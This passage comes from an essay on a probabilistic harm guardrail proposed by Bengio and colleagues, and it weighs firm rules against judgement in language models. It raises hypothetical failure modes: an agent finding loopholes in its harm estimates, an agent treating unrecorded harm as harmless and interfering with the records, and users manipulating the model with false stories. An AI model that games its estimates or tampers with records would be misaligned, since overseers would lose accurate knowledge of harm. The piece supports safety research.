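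The experiment drew the true theory from the prior, so the prior was exactly right. That favours averaging. A cautious bound helps more when the prior is wrong, a case the experiment didn't cover.

The method gives only limited support to premise 4. Its designer need not write down which acts or states to avoid, but still has to choose C, a limit on risk. The agent also needs data to learn what harm is, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how to produce that data to future work. They list other unsolved problems, including how to search for dangerous theories quickly enough and how to correct for errors in a neural network's estimates. An agent that proposes actions might also learn to find loopholes in the estimates.

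Learning about harm from records is also difficult because two theories can fit accurate records equally well, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when somebody records it. An agent could therefore decide that an unrecorded injury is harmless. A small enough κ keeps both theories. If the theory about actual harm also predicts harm from interfering with the records, the guardrail can block the first attempt to interfere. Averaging the theories' predictions might not block it, because the other theory would predict no harm from the same action.

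### Rules and judgement in language models

For language models, choosing between rules and probabilities largely means choosing between firm instructions and judgement. In Constitutional AI, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example, developers write principles in ordinary language and use them to train a model. A principle such as "avoid causing harm" covers cases nobody listed, but the model has to decide what it means in each case.

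Bengio and colleagues propose treating the possible meanings of an instruction as hypotheses. Suppose an assistant told not to damage a user's data is asked to permanently delete some old files. It assigns a 98 percent probability to the reading that deletion at the user's request is never damage, and 2 percent to the reading that any irreversible deletion is damage. If the limit on the probability of harm is 5 percent, an assistant that averages over the readings deletes the files, because the average probability of harm is 2 percent. An assistant that uses the worst reading it still considers plausible refuses or asks the user.

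A developer could instead write "never delete files permanently without confirmation". This rule leaves much less to interpret, and anyone with a record of the assistant's actions can check whether it complied. But the rule doesn't stop the assistant from overwriting the files or sending them to a stranger. The general principle covers both, as long as the assistant recognises them as damage.

Judgement is also easier to manipulate than a rule. A user can tell a false story that changes the assistant's estimate of harm, and so changes what it does. The same story doesn't affect a rule that forbids the act itself, provided the assistant can recognise the act. Neural networks' probability estimates are known to be vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them, and Bengio and colleagues count this among the obstacles to their own guardrail. A firm rule therefore makes most sense for an act that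 is easy to recognise, almost never justified and disastrous if the model misjudges it. Where exceptions are common and mistakes can be undone, a rule would often forbid the right action, so the model's judgement needs to be only moderately accurate to do better.
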